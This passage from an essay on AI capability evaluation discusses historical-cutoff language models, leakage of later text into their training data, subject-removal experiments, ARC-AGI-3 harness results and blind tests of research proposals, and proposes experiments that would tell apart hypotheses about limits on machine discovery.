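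Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie, a model whose training text predates digital computers, could learn to program. They put a few Python functions in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each new problem. Its correct programs were all simple one-liners or small changes to the examples. For the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly as models got larger.

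They also built a control, a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on web text. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language and arithmetic. The control isn't perfect, because the old text also has more copying errors and covers different subjects. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) observe in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

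These models are too weak for us to learn much about discovery from them, since even a person who struggled with school science would not find general relativity. On the harder part of a grade-school science test, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right and Talkie 35.6%, while guessing gets about 25%. Some of this weakness comes from the style of the questions. When Luo, Shinnick and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. But style can't explain most of the gap.

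None of the three models has had long practice in using tools or the extensive reinforcement learning that made language models good at mathematics, so at most they test imitation at a small scale. A fair test of current methods would need the full training process, with practice problems from before the cutoff. Some of these could come from old examination papers with worked answers.

### What spoils a cutoff test

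Text written after a model's cutoff date can easily get into its training data. Talkie's cutoff is the end of 1930, but its answers correctly identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and include some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Wrong dates in library catalogues can cause this, as can modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serial publications that the catalogue dated by the year the series began. Scientific journals are also serials, so the same mistake could put the papers a model is supposed to rediscover into its training data.

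Leaks are also hard to measure. One common method checks whether descriptions of events after the model's cutoff are harder for it to predict than descriptions of earlier events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, warns against relying on this. Later passages were harder to predict even for a model whose training data contained the test text, so something other than missing knowledge was causing the difficulty.

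Asking questions is more direct, but a forgetful model will seem clean. One version of TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 0.6% of events after 1913. By the same loose standard, it knew only 20.3% of the events before 1913. If it recalls leaked events as easily as legitimate ones, then about

0.6 / 20.3 ≈ 3%

of the later events are in its training text. The true share is probably higher, because leaked events appear less often and so are harder to remember. A single clear account of general relativity could be enough to ruin the test. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 is no solution, because, as Yakura and colleagues note, it doesn't reliably stop the model from using what it knows.

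Fine-tuning can bring in modern ideas as well. Hla's model learned to follow instructions by training on answers written by a modern language model, and Claude served as the judge while Talkie learned conversation. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers that used words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". That is much safer, but it limits what the model can learn to do.

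The supply of old text is another problem. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are about 1% of what the largest modern models train on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By the corrected scaling equation, even a network of unlimited size would have a reducible loss of 0.085 nats per token after reading a trillion tokens once, three times the 0.028 it would have after reading 20 trillion. That equation describes modern text, and old text is of lower quality. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie and TypewriterLM were also trained almost entirely on English text, whereas much of the physics Einstein read,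 and nearly all that he wrote at the time, was in German.

Hints in the prompt can give the model the hard part of the discovery. The lift experiment is the most obvious case, since thinking of it was part of Einstein's achievement. Even a neutral description of the photoelectric effect singles out one of many oddities as worth taking seriously. A fairer test would give the model every open problem from the scientific reviews of the period, including those that led nowhere, and let it choose which to pursue.

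Graders who know the answer may also read it into a model's output. To a modern reader, Hla's independent pulses look like Einstein's packets of light, but a model trained on text from before 1900 could have picked up such language from Newton, who described light as a stream of particles, or from George Stokes, who explained X-rays in the 1890s as irregular pulses in the ether. Graders could instead look for a number. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, while general relativity gives 1.75. If a model derived the larger figure from text that contained only the smaller one, graders would not have to interpret its answer generously.

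### Removing a whole subject

Historical tests have only one past and a limited amount of text to draw on. Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra suggests a more controllable test, in which researchers train a model on modern text with one subject removed and then give it textbooks on that subject. Small models can't make the largest historical discoveries, but they should score above zero on this test because a subject has easy parts.

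Removing linear algebra from the training data would require care. If 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token collection deals with linear algebra, that is 10 billion tokens. A filter that catches 99% of them still leaves 100 million, as much as 500 textbooks of 200,000 tokens each. Physics, statistics and computer graphics also use matrices, so a thorough filter would remove much of the material on those subjects too. A more isolated subject, such as knot theory, would be easier to remove.

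Researchers would then train pairs of models at several sizes. One of each pair would learn from the full collection, and the other from a version in which unrelated text replaces the missing subject. They would test the second model in four conditions:

- **No books.** Any success beyond guessing points to leaks or to general skill.
- **Reading.** The textbooks are in the prompt. The model may write as many notes as it likes, but its weights stay fixed.
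- **Weight updates.** The model trains on the textbooks and practises their exercises, with an automatic check.
- **Half the books.** The model gets only the early chapters, and may train on its own notes, examples and conjectures. The test covers the later chapters.

The questions should range from those that the books answer directly to problems that depend on a long chain of new concepts. For each condition, the share of the gap that the model closes is

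G = (S − S_none) / (S_full − S_none),

where S is its score, S_none its score without books and S_full the score of the twin that trained on everything. If these are 35%, 5% and 65%, the model has closed half the gap.

Two controls would show whether the test is fair. One would give the same books to students who don't know the subject, to check that people can learn it from them. The other would give the models a book of the same length about an invented country, with its own laws and geography. Learning this material requires new facts but few new concepts, so a model that fails has trouble learning from text even when the concepts are familiar.

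Byrnes's view implies that reading will close little of the gap on the hardest problems at any model size. Models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters might close 5%, 6% and 6% of it. Those who think that notes and cached activations can replace changes to the weights should expect about 5%, 20% and 45%. If weight updates close the gap and reading doesn't, the limit applies only to frozen models. If both level off while students succeed, that would be evidence for a ceiling on current methods. The half-book condition comes closest to research, because nobody gives the model the later concepts.

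A large AI company could afford the experiment. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about twice as many as Chinchilla's training took. Talkie's programming test resembles the reading condition, but with example programs in place of a textbook. Performance on that test improves slowly with scale, which is consistent with both continued slow progress and an approaching plateau.

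### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning without retraining. François Chollet, who devised the ARC series, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this measure, high skill at a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data.

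In ARC-AGI-3, an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it what the squares represent, how the actions work or how to win. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that the score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number that people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means the agent was at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level.

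The best verified score on the semi-private set of games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports those released on 4 December. The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry from one step to the next. A provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning.

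| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's results include a false plateau. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at four increasing levels of reasoning effort, and the shrinking gains might have suggested a limit not far above 63%. With the adapter, it scored at least 98% at every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its weights. In their harness, the model wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program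 against what happened in the game and used it to plan. They reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but that can't explain most of the rise.

These results refute the claim that a frozen model can't learn unfamiliar rules efficiently. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and invented its own shorthand to keep track of each game. A model can also preserve what it learns in written notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. It recorded confirmed rules, useful programs and rejected guesses in files that persisted beyond its context window.

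The games don't refute Byrnes's claim, because they require few new concepts. Players need only basic notions that people have before school, such as objects and counting. Each game has new rules, but none requires the player to build up a subject over years.

The low scores at the start were also partly due to selection, because ARC Prize designs each new version to measure what current systems still can't do. The speed of improvement is more informative. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, the winning score in the foundation's competition rose from 24% in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), to 91.25% a year later. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Sceptics and optimists can therefore record their predictions before anyone has a score.

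### Research scored by what happens later

Every test so far has an answer that somebody knows. If a model is asked to propose research on open problems, neither it nor its graders can have seen the result beforehand. Such a test is slow because someone has to carry out the research.

A good test would collect proposals from models and from scientists in the same field, hide who wrote each one, and fund a random selection from both groups. The same teams would carry out all the projects. Some years later, judges who still didn't know the source would assess whether each project had produced something others used. Models can write many plausible proposals, so each side should submit only the few it ranks highest, which would test its judgement about what to pursue.

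The test needs many projects because most research has modest results. Suppose that 10% of the scientists' projects lead to something important, compared with 5% of the models'. The study would need about 435 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. That may be feasible in machine learning, where an experiment can take days, but it would be very expensive in biology. Success in machine learning might not carry over to other fields, but it would still matter because a new learning principle would probably come from machine-learning research.

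One round of testing would compare scientists with only one generation of models. To test for a ceiling, researchers would have to repeat the comparison as models improve and see whether the gap between models and scientists stops closing. They should also test whether models can carry out projects that scientists have chosen. A model that does this well but keeps choosing poor projects lacks judgement rather than technical skill.

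### Results that would separate the hypotheses

No single test separates all the explanations for a failure, but together they could. The table gives the results to expect under each.

| Hypothesis | Larger knowledge-cutoff models | Removed subject | Choice of research projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods have no ceiling here | They rediscover more, including new principles | Reading or weight updates close the gap as models grow | Models catch up with scientists |
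| Progress is slow or costly | They rediscover more, at a steeply rising cost | The gap shrinks slowly without levelling off | Models improve a little with each generation |
| Only frozen models are stuck | They level off unless they keep training on their own work | Reading levels off, but weight updates close the gap | Models do worse on long projects unless they retrain |
| Current methods can't build new concepts | They recombine old ideas but find no new principles at any size | Reading and weight updates both level off, while students succeed | Models match scientists in mature fields but not in new ones |
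| Models lack judgement about what to pursue | They succeed when told which puzzle matters, but not when they must choose | The gap closes | Models keep choosing worse projects but carry out assigned ones well |
| The test is faulty | Results change with better transcription, fewer hints or blind grading | Models fail even on the invented country | Results change when judges don't know who wrote the proposals |
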